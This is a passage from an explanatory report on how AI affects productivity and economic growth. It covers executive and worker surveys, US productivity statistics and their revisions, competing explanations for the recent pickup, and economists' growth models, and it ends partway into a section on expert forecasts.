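Executives are better placed than most workers to see whether saved time turns into sales. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed senior executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. They asked how AI had affected sales per employee over the past three years and what effect the executives expected over the next three.

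About 69% of the firms used AI, but 89% of executives reported no effect on productivity so far. The average reported effect was a 0.29% gain over three years. Executives expected an average gain of 1.4% over the next three years, and those in the United States expected 2.3%.

The 0.29% is a rough estimate because executives chose between broad categories. The researchers counted a small gain as 2.5%, a large one as 7.5% and "no impact" as zero. An executive whose firm had gained half a percent might well have chosen "no impact". If all of the 89% who chose it had gained that much, the average gain would be about 0.7%. Executives also face the same difficulty as the programmers, because they cannot see what their sales would have been without AI.

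There is some reason to take executives' forecasts seriously. In earlier rounds of these surveys, firms that forecast sales growth ten percentage points higher than others later grew about five points faster. The forecasts were therefore informative, although the differences between them were too large. But sales in an ordinary year are much easier to predict than the effects of a new technology, and executives have no comparable record of predicting such effects.

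About 3,000 American employees answered the same questions. Their estimate of how much AI had already raised productivity was higher than the executives' estimate, but they expected a smaller gain over the next three years, about 0.9%. They also expected AI to create jobs at their firms, while executives expected it to cut them. If the two groups work at similar firms, at least one must be wrong about employment.

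The wording of the question can change the answer even when the same person gives both. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, asked nearly 750 executives, mostly chief financial officers, how much AI had raised output per worker in 2025. The average answer was 1.8%. They also asked how much AI had changed revenue and employment, which gives a second estimate:

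implied productivity growth = revenue growth due to AI − employment growth due to AI

This came to only 0.6%. For 2026, executives expected a gain of 3.0% when asked directly, but their forecasts of revenue and employment implied 1.8%.

Baslandze and colleagues think the gap probably reflects delays in revenue and improvements in quality that do not yet bring in money. A finance team that produces its monthly report in two days instead of four, with better charts, has become more productive in an ordinary sense, but this does not increase the company's sales. The researchers also note that the productivity gain executives reported for 2025 was about the same as the gain implied for 2026, as we would expect if revenue followed a year later. However, the 2026 figure was a forecast by the same executives, so it may show only that they believed revenue would come later. The executives may also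 have overrated AI when asked for a general impression, as the programmers did, and been more careful about revenue and staff numbers, which they track.

### When self-reports help a forecaster

People report most reliably on things they can observe, such as whether they used AI last week and roughly what they did with the time it freed. Questions about use don't require anyone to guess what would have happened without AI, and asking the same group repeatedly can show how quickly a technology is spreading. In the British part of the executive survey, the share of firms using AI rose from 61% in early 2025 to 71% by the following winter, and executives' own use rose from 0.9 to 1.4 hours a week.

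Trends in reported time savings are harder to interpret. InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026) describes a survey by the software company Atlassian in which the share of developers who reported saving at least ten hours a week fell from 68% to 26% in a year. AI coding tools improved greatly over that year, so they probably had not become less useful. Atlassian may have surveyed different developers the second time, or developers may have stopped comparing their work with how they used to do it by hand. Engineering leaders in the survey also said they spent more time than developers did managing and correcting AI output.

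Self-reports can also help identify the next bottleneck. A forecaster can learn little about the pace of discovery from the scientists' seven hours, but the scientists' growing backlogs are a reason to watch laboratory capacity. Similarly, a firm whose programmers say they are waiting for code reviews has identified what is limiting its output.

The work people turn down may be more informative than their estimates of how much AI helps them. Some programmers turned down $50 an hour because they would have had to do half their tasks without AI. Giving up that money shows that they valued the tools, although they may have valued the ease as much as the speed.

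Forecasters cannot correct for optimism by subtracting a fixed amount from the time savings people report. METR's first group overestimated the time they saved by 39 percentage points, but they were experts using early-2025 tools on familiar code, and the same correction would make little sense for a new support agent or for someone using Fable 5. It is safer to treat reported savings as one piece of evidence among several. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that when METR assessed how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic in 2026, it used staff surveys and about 15 interviews alongside data on model performance, computing power and staffing. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their previous pace on well-defined tasks, but the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how it analysed the benchmarks. AI's effect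 is hard to measure even with much better data than a survey provides.

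## What US productivity data show about AI through 2026

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' first estimates show that American businesses outside farming produced 2.1% more per hour of work in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. They also show that output per hour grew at an annual rate of 3.6% within the quarter, because output rose 3.7% and hours only 0.1%. Times of Oman's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) also gives the Bureau's longer comparison, in which productivity has grown 2.2% a year since the end of 2019, against 1.5% a year from 2007 to 2019. Economists disagree about how much of that 0.7-point difference comes from AI.

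The Bureau will probably raise its quarterly productivity figure, which relied on GDP growth of 3.4%. Statisticians have since revised GDP growth to 4.3%, partly because companies invested more in software and AI than the early data suggested (Brown, 2026, *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*). If nonfarm businesses, which produce about 76% of GDP, account for the whole revision, their output grew about 1.2 points faster than first reported (0.9 ÷ 0.76). With hours unchanged, productivity growth would then be about 4.8% for the quarter and 2.4% for the year.

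### How much of the pickup is TFP growth

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity* (2026) gives annual figures for private nonfarm businesses up to 2025.

| Growth per year | 2007–19 | 2019–25 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 2.1% | 2.7% | 3.0% | 2.6% |
| Hours worked | 0.6% | 0.5% | −0.1% | 0.4% |
| Output per hour | 1.5% | 2.2% | 3.0% | 2.2% |
| TFP | 0.6% | 1.0% | 1.5% | 0.8% |

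Output per hour grew 0.7 percentage points faster after 2019 than in the previous business cycle. A little over half of that pickup came from faster growth in total factor productivity (0.4 points), which economists associate with better technology and organisation. Much of the rest came from more capital per hour.

The year-by-year figures fit an AI explanation less well. TFP growth almost halved in 2025, to 0.8%, when AI spending became large enough to stand out in national investment totals. One year is weak evidence, but even that figure may be too high. For the latest year, the Bureau sorts capital into six broad types instead of 90, so an AI server counts as ordinary equipment. Servers should get a larger weight than most equipment because they lose value so quickly, as personal computers did in the 1990s. If firms shifted spending towards servers in 2025, capital input probably grew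 faster than the Bureau first estimated, and TFP grew more slowly.

### The timing

Productivity growth picked up in mid-2022, months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. In his August 2026 paper for the Economic Innovation Group, Syverson takes this timing as evidence that AI did not start the acceleration by itself, because AI investment at that point was still tiny compared with the economy. He notes that Americans were changing jobs and founding businesses at unusually high rates as the pandemic eased. Both can raise productivity by moving workers from weaker firms to stronger ones.

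AI could still be helping to sustain productivity growth that something else started. Adoption sped up in 2024 and 2025, and Brynjolfsson had always expected the gains to come only after firms had spent years reorganising. Syverson thinks the longer productivity growth stays faster, the more plausible it becomes that AI is playing an important role.

Surveys of executives suggest roughly how large that role might be. Yotzov and colleagues found an average gain of 0.29% over three years, which is about 0.1 percentage points a year, or a seventh of the pickup. The revenue and employment changes that executives reported to Baslandze and colleagues imply a gain of 0.6% for 2025 alone, which would be most of the pickup.

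### Sectors that use AI and sectors that don't

If AI caused the faster growth, productivity should have accelerated most in the sectors that use AI most. To test this, Syverson calculated each sector's contribution to national productivity growth, which is roughly the sector's own productivity growth multiplied by its share of all hours worked. He then subtracted each sector's contribution in 2007–19 from its contribution in 2019–25. For example, if productivity growth rises from 1% to 3% a year in a sector with a tenth of all hours, the sector's contribution rises by 0.2 percentage points.

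He compared these changes with the share of firms in each sector that used AI in 2025, counting larger employers more heavily. Information, finance and professional services used it most, while mining, construction, and hotels and restaurants used it least. Contributions rose more in sectors that used more AI, but the link was weak enough that it could be due to chance.

Retail weakens the link more than any other sector, because few retailers use AI and their productivity growth accelerated sharply. When Syverson leaves retail out, the correlation more than doubles and is much less likely to be due to chance. He warns that dropping a sector because it doesn't fit is risky.

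Retail should stay in the comparison because its gains don't look like a statistical accident. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity* page reports that retail output per hour grew 2.9% in 2025 and names retail among the leading industries for TFP growth in 2024. Retail therefore shows that something other than heavy AI use could raise productivity a lot in these years, and the same thing may have been happening in other sectors. Even a strong correlation between AI use and productivity growth would be hard to interpret, because the comparison starts in 2019 and the sectors that now use the most AI are also the ones whose staff could most easily work from home during the pandemic.

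Output per hour at software publishers rose by 12.9% in 2025, after rising by 4.0% in 2024, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026). That increase would fit with AI coding tools saving programmers a lot of time. But productivity rose in only 15 of the 30 service industries that the Bureau selected, and it fell by 10.8% in wired telecommunications. When results vary this much, a few industries will have large gains for reasons unrelated to AI.

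Factories have contributed very little to recent productivity growth. Manufacturing productivity has grown by only 0.5% a year since 2019, according to the September edition of the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). In the 1920s, by contrast, manufacturing produced most of the economy's TFP growth.

### Surplus workers

The most detailed case against crediting AI is *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, which the economist Philip Luck wrote for CSIS, a Washington think tank, in July 2026. He argues that firms kept more workers than they needed in 2020 and 2021 because they expected demand to recover sooner than it did, and that they later let the surplus shrink. If a warehouse that needs 90 workers has 100, it gets a one-time 11% rise in output per worker when the extra ten leave, even though nobody has become better at the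 work.

Luck finds that output has grown at about the same rate since 2022 as it did in 2013–19, but annual growth in labour input has been about 1.3 percentage points lower. During the internet boom of 1995–2000, by contrast, output growth rose from its usual 3% a year to about 5%. He thinks the recent pattern looks more like the recovery from the 2008 financial crisis, when firms produced more without hiring many people.

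This comparison depends heavily on the years Luck chose. In 2013–19, millions of unemployed Americans were returning to work, so hours grew unusually fast. Since 2019, output has grown faster than it did in 2007–19, the period used in the Bureau's table, and hours have grown at nearly the same rate. Luck also describes hours as falling today. They fell by 0.1% in 2024 but rose by 0.4% in 2025, so "flat" would be more accurate.

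Firms can increase output without adding hours by adopting labour-saving technology or by using up a surplus of workers, and the national figures would look the same in both cases. CSIS concedes this and relies on differences between industries to tell the two apart.

Luck used six measures of how exposed each industry is to AI, including one based on about two million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude. None of them predicted which industries cut back on hours after 2022 or where productivity accelerated. The number of surplus workers an industry had kept through 2021 did predict how much its growth in hours later slowed, even after he accounted for exposure to AI.

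This is good evidence that surplus workers mattered, and that AI had not transformed whole industries by 2024, when his industry data end. It is much weaker evidence about 2025 and 2026, when firms used far more AI. Errors in the data may also exaggerate the link with surplus workers. If statisticians recorded too many hours for an industry in 2021, it will seem to have kept surplus workers that year and shed them afterwards.

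Luck also cites a measure of TFP from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco that tries to remove the effect of people and machines working harder. It grew by only 0.07% in the year to the first quarter of 2026, while output per hour grew by about 2.5%. If the measure is right, almost none of that year's growth came from better technology. But economists have to infer how hard people and machines are working, so a single year's result can easily be wrong.

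The surplus-worker explanation will become easier to test with time. Firms can shed the same surplus only once, so productivity growth should fall back towards its old rate when hiring returns to normal. In 2025, hours grew again and productivity still rose by more than 2%. Another two or three such years would be hard to explain by firms shedding workers they had kept on in 2021.

### Building AI and using it

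AI can raise GDP before anyone uses it, because a data centre counts as investment while companies are building it. This contribution to GDP is separate from any productivity gain among the firms that later rent the data centre's computers.

Headlines about AI investment often exaggerate its effect on GDP because much of the equipment is imported, and statisticians subtract imports when calculating GDP. If a company spends $10 billion on a data centre, including $6 billion on imported chips and servers, investment rises by $10 billion and imports by $6 billion, so GDP rises by $4 billion.

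Jason Furman calculated that investment in software and information-processing equipment made up 4% of American GDP in the first half of 2025 but accounted for 92% of its growth, according to Fortune (2025). The widely repeated 92% figure compares growth in spending with growth in GDP, without subtracting imports. Furman thought interest rates and electricity prices would probably have been lower without the boom, and he guessed very roughly that extra growth elsewhere would have replaced about half of what AI added. Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026) find that the boom raised demand much more than it raised American GDP in the first three quarters of 2025.

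Federal Reserve economists have made a similar calculation for the first quarter of 2026, when the economy grew at an annual rate of 2.1%. They estimate that spending on AI software, data centres, power and computers added about 0.73 percentage points to that rate, according to Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026). The contribution would have been nearly 1.2 points, but net imports of computers and parts reduced it by 0.45 points, or almost two fifths.

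In November 2026, Furman estimated in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* that building data centres had so far raised American GDP by about 0.3%. Including the effect of the accompanying stock market boom raises the estimate to about 0.6%. These figures are changes in the level of GDP, so they look small beside contributions to annual growth. The Federal Reserve economists' 0.73 points is an annual rate, equivalent to about 0.18% of GDP in one quarter, and it includes software as well as data centres.

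Furman's estimate also limits how much of the productivity pickup could come from construction. Even if building the data centres had taken no extra hours of work, an extra 0.3% of GDP spread over three years would raise growth in output per hour by only about 0.1 points a year. The real effect must be smaller, because construction took many hours of work. Most of the 0.7-point pickup must therefore have come from something else, and Furman calls the signs of productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large".

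In the 1990s, efficiency gains in American chipmaking raised American TFP. Foreign factories now make most of the advanced chips in American data centres, and the gains from producing them count towards other countries' productivity.

### How long it takes to detect a change

Quarterly productivity growth varies so much that a forecaster can learn little from any one release. The table gives annual rates for the last eleven quarters.

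| | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter | Fourth quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 0.2% | 3.7% | 3.7% | 1.4% |
| 2025 | −0.9% | 4.2% | 5.2% | 1.6% |
| 2026 | 0.8% | 2.1% | 3.6% | – |

These rates average 2.3% and have a standard deviation of about 1.9 percentage points, which is a measure of how far a typical quarter falls from the average. If each quarter's deviation is independent of the others, the average of n quarters has a standard error of 1.9 ÷ √n. A common rule is to treat a difference as real when it is at least twice the standard error, which gives:

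quarters needed = (2 × 1.9 ÷ difference in growth)²

A forecaster needs (3.8 ÷ 0.7)² ≈ 30 quarters of data, or seven and a half years, to tell 2.2% growth from 1.5% growth. Even then, the test would miss a real change about half the time, because random variation could pull the measured average below 2.2%. Detecting the change 80% of the time takes nearly 60 quarters.

Only 17 quarters have passed since mid-2022. The standard error of average growth over that period is about 0.46 points, so a 0.7-point difference is about one and a half standard errors. If true growth had stayed at 1.5%, chance alone would produce an average this high about 6% of the time.

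Larger changes in growth can be detected sooner, because the time needed is inversely proportional to the square of the change. Past technology booms raised growth by up to 1.5 percentage points, an increase that would take about seven quarters to detect. An increase of three points would take two quarters. The data since mid-2022 can therefore rule out an AI boom much larger than any past technology boom, but they cannot establish a modest one.

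The calculation may overstate the noise. Growth was slowest in the first quarter of all three years, so some seasonal variation probably remains even after the Bureau's seasonal adjustment. Comparing each quarter only with the same quarter in other years lowers the standard deviation to about 0.9 points and the time needed to about seven quarters. Three years are too few to rely on that result, but forecasters can avoid most of the seasonal problem by looking at growth over a full year.

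In another respect, the calculation is too optimistic because it assumes that luck averages out from one quarter to the next. But a surplus of workers can take years to run down, shifting productivity growth in the same direction throughout. Even with enough data to be confident that growth was faster, a forecaster may not know whether the cause will last.

Revisions add to the uncertainty. In January 2026, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) put growth in output per hour at 1.9% for the year to the third quarter of 2025. By September, the Bureau had raised its figure for the same period to 2.5%, a revision of 0.6 points, which is almost as large as the 0.7-point pickup.

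Much of that revision came from new estimates of hours worked. In March, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) lowered its estimates of hours for six consecutive quarters of data and left output unchanged. This accounted for part of the increase in measured productivity growth since 2019 from 2.0% to 2.2% a year.

Such corrections change average growth less over longer periods. A 1% error in the latest level of hours changes one-year productivity growth by one percentage point, but changes average annual growth since 2019 by only about 0.15 points.

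### Interest rates, budgets and the comparison with Europe

Central banks need to know whether the pickup will last, because faster productivity growth lets pay and output rise without pushing up prices. Economists at the Federal Reserve have mostly been cautious. Carollo and colleagues attribute most of the pickup to older causes, and Faria-e-Castro and Ozkan think the economy may be early in a J-curve. On either view, a central bank would be unwise to set interest rates as if an AI boom had already arrived.

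Healthy profits and low inflation persuaded Greenspan in 1996, but only the healthy profits are present today. In the year to the second quarter of 2026, profits per unit of output at nonfinancial corporations rose by 17.8%, and workers' share of business output was the lowest since records began in 1947. But nonfarm businesses' prices rose by 5.0% over that year and hourly pay by only 3.7%, so higher prices can explain the profits without any unmeasured productivity growth. Consumer prices were 3.8% higher in October than a year earlier, and Brown suggests that the economy's strength could make it easier for the Federal Reserve to raise rates.

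In February 2026, the Congressional Budget Office added a productivity gain from AI to its baseline forecast for the first time. The Office estimates that if productivity grew 0.1 percentage points a year more slowly, federal deficits would rise by about $300 billion over ten years. CSIS calculates that the government would have to borrow about $2.2 trillion more if the part of the pickup in productivity growth that came from slower growth in hours disappeared.

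Europe is a useful comparison because its firms can buy the same AI tools, and most of the British firms that Yotzov and colleagues surveyed were using AI by last winter. Yet output per hour has grown much more slowly in the euro area than in the United States since the pandemic, and the gap opened before chatbots were widely used. American firms may be better at using AI, but differences in employment policy offer a simpler explanation for at least part of the gap. European governments paid firms to keep their workers during the pandemic, while many American workers lost their jobs and found new ones elsewhere.

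## How forecasters turn AI capability into economic growth

American data cannot yet confirm or rule out a modest effect of AI on productivity growth, so most forecasters start from what AI can do and estimate how much output that would add. Their answers are far apart. Daron Acemoglu, who had earlier questioned whether computers raised productivity in manufacturing, calculated in 2024 that AI would add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to TFP growth. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has said that AI could push economic growth to 10 or 15% a year, according to Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*

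Part of the gap comes from different expectations about what AI will be able to do. But forecasters who agree on that can still disagree about how much of the economy's costs AI will affect, whether the remaining work will hold output back, and how long firms will take to use AI.

### Cost shares and Hulten's theorem

Hulten's theorem, named after the economist Charles Hulten, says how much a small improvement in one part of an economy raises the productivity of the whole:

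rise in TFP = share of total costs × percentage cost saving

Suppose AI cuts the cost of some tasks by 30%, and those tasks make up 5% of all costs. TFP then rises by 0.05 × 30% = 1.5%. The economy can produce what it did before with 1.5% fewer resources and use the freed resources to produce more. Even if AI reduced the cost of these tasks to zero, the formula would give a TFP gain of only 5%.

Acemoglu applied the theorem in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He estimated that AI could affect tasks worth 20% of GDP and that firms would find it profitable to automate 23% of those within ten years, which comes to 4.6% of GDP. AI would save 27% of the labour cost of these tasks, and labour made up 53.5% of their total cost, so their total cost would fall by 14.4%. Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives a TFP gain of 0.66% over the decade, or about 0.07 percentage points a year.

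He suspected that even this was too high. The experiments behind the 27% covered tasks that AI can learn easily because success is easy to recognise. Later gains would have to come from work that depends on context and has no clear measure of success. In an early draft, he lowered his estimate from 0.71% to under 0.55% to allow for this. Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), a blog post about that draft, says that 0.71 percentage points a year would have been plausible, but Acemoglu meant 0.71% over ten years.

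In *AI and Growth*, Aghion and Bunel (2024) used the same formula with their own reading of the evidence and got a gain ten times as large. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), from Anthropic's research institute, describes three scenarios for 2030 instead of a single forecast. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* sets out the inputs side by side.

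| | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Korinek: modest | Korinek: substantial | Korinek: extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the economy in tasks AI could affect | 20% | 60% | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of those tasks where firms use it | 23% | 50% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Cost saving where they use it | 27% | 40% | 26% | 36% | 55% |
| Labour's share of costs | 53.5% | 57% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Total TFP gain | 0.66% in 10 years | 6.8% in 10 years | 0.7% in 6 years | 3.1% in 6 years | 13.4% in 6 years |
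| Percentage points per year | 0.07 | 0.68 | 0.12 | 0.51 | 2.10 |

(Korinek and colleagues measure savings in logarithms, which give large savings more weight, so multiplying the percentages in their columns gives too low a result.)

Each of Aghion and Bunel's inputs differs from Acemoglu's by at most a factor of three, but together the differences multiply to a little over 10 (3.0 × 2.2 × 1.5 × 1.07). Aghion and Bunel also made an estimate that uses none of these inputs. They assumed that AI would raise growth as much as past technological revolutions did, and got 0.8 to 1.3 percentage points a year.

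Acemoglu's estimate of the cost saving now looks much too low. In the experiments he relied on, from 2022 and 2023, people worked 1.2 to 1.6 times as fast with AI. *AI Economics* (2026), a blog post, compares these results with Anthropic's data on how people used its chatbot Claude in late 2025, which imply speed-ups of 9 to 12 times. The TFP gain grows less than the speed-up, because nobody can save more than 100% of the cost of a task. Working ten times as fast saves 90% of the time, about three times Acemoglu's 27%. With his other inputs unchanged, the TFP gain would be 2.2% over ten years.

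Anthropic's own estimate from these data is 1.8 percentage points a year, or 0.7 to 1.2 after allowing for tasks where Claude fails and for new bottlenecks. One reason the estimate is so much higher is that Anthropic does not exclude tasks that are unprofitable to automate, reasoning that people who already use Claude for a task must find it worthwhile. But people choose to use Claude for tasks it does well, so the speed-ups in these data probably exaggerate how much Claude would speed up other work. An experiment that assigns the tasks avoids this problem.

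AI has also spread faster than Acemoglu's inputs imply. By the end of 2025, workers were using AI for 5.7% of their tasks (Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). Acemoglu had expected firms to automate tasks worth 4.6% of GDP after ten years. The two figures are only roughly comparable, because workers can use AI for a task without automating it profitably. But if AI saved 27% of the labour cost of those 5.7%, TFP would already be 0.8% higher, more than the 0.66% he expected for the whole decade. Executives have so far reported smaller gains, about 0.3% over three years. Even so, his forecast is probably too low, mainly because it is based on the AI of 2023.

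### Why one slow task can limit the total

Hulten's theorem works for small improvements because they hardly change cost shares. After a large improvement, the cheaper task makes up a smaller share of total costs, as brass did in the apples-and-brass economy, so further progress on it adds less to output.

How quickly this happens depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily people replace one thing with another when relative prices change. If the elasticity is one half, a 1% fall in the price of one task relative to another raises its relative use by only about 0.5%.

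Take an economy with two equally important tasks, A and B, and an elasticity of one half. Its output is:

total output = 2 ÷ (1/A + 1/B)

| Output of A | Output of B | Total output | A's share of costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 50% |
| 2 | 1 | 1.33 | 33% |
| 10 | 1 | 1.82 | 9% |
| 100 | 1 | 1.98 | 1% |
| Unlimited | 1 | 2.00 | 0% |

The same formula gives a driver's average speed over two stretches of road of equal length. If the first stretch took no time at all, the average speed would only double, because the second would still take as long as before. Unlimited output of A therefore raises combined output no more than doubling the output of both tasks would.

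The table makes the strong assumption that B's output stays the same. If AI takes over A completely, the people who did A can move to B. If they are as good at B as the people already there, B's output doubles and the total rises to 4 instead of 2. So the size of a bottleneck depends partly on where displaced workers go.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, apply this reasoning to the American economy. They call the tasks that limit output "weak links". Their general formula for the gain from unlimited output of some tasks, where s is those tasks' share of GDP and σ is the elasticity, is:

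new output ÷ old output = (1 ÷ (1 − s))^(σ ÷ (1 − σ))

Software makes up about 2% of GDP. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, unlimited free software would raise GDP by about 2%. Jones and Tonetti prefer an elasticity of 0.3, which lowers the gain to under 1%. They estimate that all the work people could do remotely on a computer makes up a third of GDP. If that work became unlimited and free, GDP would rise by just under 20% at an elasticity of 0.3 and by 50% at 0.5, and would more than triple at 0.75.

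These calculations also hold the output of all other work fixed. If displaced office workers moved into the remaining jobs and raised output there by 30%, the gain at an elasticity of 0.3 would be about 55% instead of just under 20%. That is still far from unlimited, but it would be a very large change in living standards.

Jones and Tonetti also built a model in which automation speeds up research, and research leads to better machines and more automation. In one version, machines improve about 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people, as they have across American business since 1950. Growth in income per person then rises only from 2.0% to 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than if growth had never sped up. In the other version, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth starts at 4.2%, passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040.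 Income becomes infinite around 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. That is impossible in a real economy, so some limit that the model leaves out would have to prevent it.

American private business output has grown by 2.7% a year since 2019, so the faster version does not describe the economy so far. The slower version is hard to check. Jones and Tonetti ran it with 3% of tasks impossible to automate, with every task eventually automated, and with an assumption in between. The three paths look the same for about 75 years, though they end very differently.

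Jones and Tonetti's model depends on ChatGPT's answers about which tasks firms had automated in each period, a measurement they themselves call heroic. If the true pace of automation was half what ChatGPT reported, their lower bound on how much faster machines have improved than people falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1. This uncertainty affects their growth rates but not their general argument about weak links.

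### If machines could do every task

The bottleneck argument holds only if there is essential work that machines cannot do. In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek (2023) review what standard growth models predict if machines can do all essential work.

Today, a company that doubles its machines without hiring anyone gets less than twice the output, because it doesn't have enough workers to run them. If machines could do every job, including building more machines, doubling them would double output. Suppose $100 of machines produces $40 of output a year, the owners spend half of that on new machines, and $5 of the old machines wears out. The stock of machines grows by $15, or 15%, and output grows at the same rate, even without new inventions. If better technology raises yearly output to $60 per $100 of machines, growth rises to 25%, so growth would keep speeding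 up as long as technology kept improving.

Land and natural resources would slow this down. In Trammell and Korinek's version with scarce resources, long-run growth is:

growth = TFP growth ÷ (1 − machines' share of income)

Machines and other capital now earn about a third of income, so TFP growth of 1% a year supports economic growth of about 1.5%. If machines replaced all labour and natural resources kept 5% of income, the machines' share would be 95%, and the same TFP growth would support economic growth of 20% a year. This assumes that machines can partly make up for scarce resources. If some resource has no adequate substitute, its supply would limit growth.

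Jones and Tonetti's model also predicts explosive growth once every task is automated, so the two papers agree about the economics. The main question is whether some tasks will continue to need people. Jones and Tonetti give the examples of running a kindergarten class, rewiring an old building and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. If tasks like these made up 5% of all tasks and always needed people, unlimited automation of the rest would raise output about 3.6-fold, assuming an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.3. Growth would then fall to the slow rate at which people get better at the remaining 5%.

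Trammell and Korinek reply that people have a finite set of physical and mental abilities, so once machines have all of them, they can also do any new job that people might move to. This argument is more persuasive about what machines could do than about what customers will want. Some customers may insist on a human priest, nanny or footballer, and their spending could shift towards such services as everything else gets cheaper.

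AI could also raise growth by speeding up research before it can do most other work. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that Acemoglu dismisses this possibility in a single sentence, even though making research rely more on computing could double productivity growth. Trammell and Korinek are less sure, citing an estimate of how quickly ideas become harder to find. It implies that automating research alone would raise long-run technological growth from a third of the population growth rate to half of it. Progress could still surge before growth settled at that rate. If AI software were as efficient as the human brain, the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers, and this capacity has been doubling about every ten months. The surge would be smaller if researchers mostly need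 results from factories, clinics and laboratories, which chips cannot supply.

The economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas expect AI's capabilities to keep growing explosively but think double-digit economic growth is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They argue that it would require five things at once: fast automation throughout the economy, continued high spending on whatever machines produce, enough demand and investment, no cyberattacks that destroy much of the gain, and explosive technological progress from automated research. They consider growth of 4 to 5% a more reasonable baseline, and have bet that American GDP per head will not grow by 15% in any year through 2033.

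The requirement for an explosion in technology seems too strong, because in Trammell and Korinek's models automating production is enough on its own for very fast growth. But fast automation throughout the economy over 15 years is still a demanding condition. Moll and Imas also suggest that, before choosing a growth rate, forecasters ask how much richer people will be. An economy growing by 4.7% a year doubles in 15 years, while one growing by 16.6% a year becomes ten times as large in 15 years and a hundred times as large in 30.

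In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and GDP growth reaches 15% a year. This is much higher than the scenario's 2.1 points of annual TFP growth because the TFP figure is a six-year average, while 15% is the rate reached by 2030, and because GDP also grows when firms add machines. In their modest scenario, AI adds less than half a point to growth.

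### Whether AI will repeat earlier delays

Steam took about 80 years to have a large effect on productivity, and electricity about 40. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI's effects will also take decades. They distinguish between better AI models, useful products built with them, and the changes that people and organisations make to use those products. A company can release a new model to everyone in a day, but a hospital that wants to use it for diagnosis still has to test it, train its doctors and decide who is responsible for mistakes. A better model does little to speed up most of these steps.

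There are good reasons to expect a shorter delay for AI than for electricity. Factory owners had to replace machines and often whole buildings, while most office workers already have the computer and internet connection they need. AI companies do have to build data centres and power supplies, but thousands of customers can share each one. Unlike electric motors, AI can also help with the reorganisation, for example by writing the software that connects a firm's old systems or by drafting new procedures.

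Adoption figures support this only if they measure the same thing. A widely quoted comparison found that 40% of American adults had used generative AI within two years of its first mass-market product, compared with 20% who used personal computers after three years. Narayanan and Kapoor object that a computer cost far more than a chatbot and that many people used AI only occasionally. Comparing the share of work done with each technology, or the share of workers using it, is more informative.

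| Measure | Earlier technology | AI since ChatGPT's release in late 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of work | Electricity: under 5% of American factory power 16 years after the first factory motor, 25% after 26 years | 5.7% of work tasks after about 3 years |
| Share of workers | Computers: about a quarter of American workers 3 years after the IBM PC, about half after 16 years | 62% of workers in 32 countries said in 2026 that AI had saved them time in the past year |

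The pairs are imperfect matches because factory power is not the same as work tasks, the second AI figure covers many countries, and some people used computers at work before the IBM PC appeared in 1981. But AI is so far ahead on both measures that better data would probably not reverse the result.

Firms can adopt a technology quickly without reorganising their work around it quickly. Adoption figures for electricity include motors that turned the old shafts, and those for AI include people who use a chatbot to tidy up an email. Carollo and colleagues find that AI use is growing rapidly among American firms, but most still use it very little or not at all. In software firms that use it heavily, code review has become an obstacle. AI will probably take less than forty years to have its main effect, but adoption figures cannot show whether it will take ten or twenty-five.

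As with electric motors, the same total gain adds much more to annual growth if it arrives in ten years than in twenty-five. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) counts 42% of jobs as exposed to AI, meaning that AI could automate at least half of their activities. It uses the spread of the commercial web and cloud computing as a guide to how AI will spread. It still projects that AI will raise GDP by only 1.5% by 2035.

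### What economists and AI experts expect

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) collected separate forecasts of AI's capabilities and of its economic effects. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and covered 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and policy organisations, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of unusually accurate predictions, and 401 members of the public. Respondents took eight hours on average to complete it.

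They were asked which of three descriptions would best match AI in 2030:

- Slow progress: AI is a useful assistant that can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take a skilled person a day.
- Moderate progress: AI can do almost all such jobs that take five days, and taxis can drive themselves anywhere a person can.
- Rapid progress: AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, as cheaply and reliably as people do them today.

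On average, economists put the probabilities of these at 39%, 47% and 14%. The table shows each group's median forecast for annual GDP growth, first all things considered and then assuming rapid progress.

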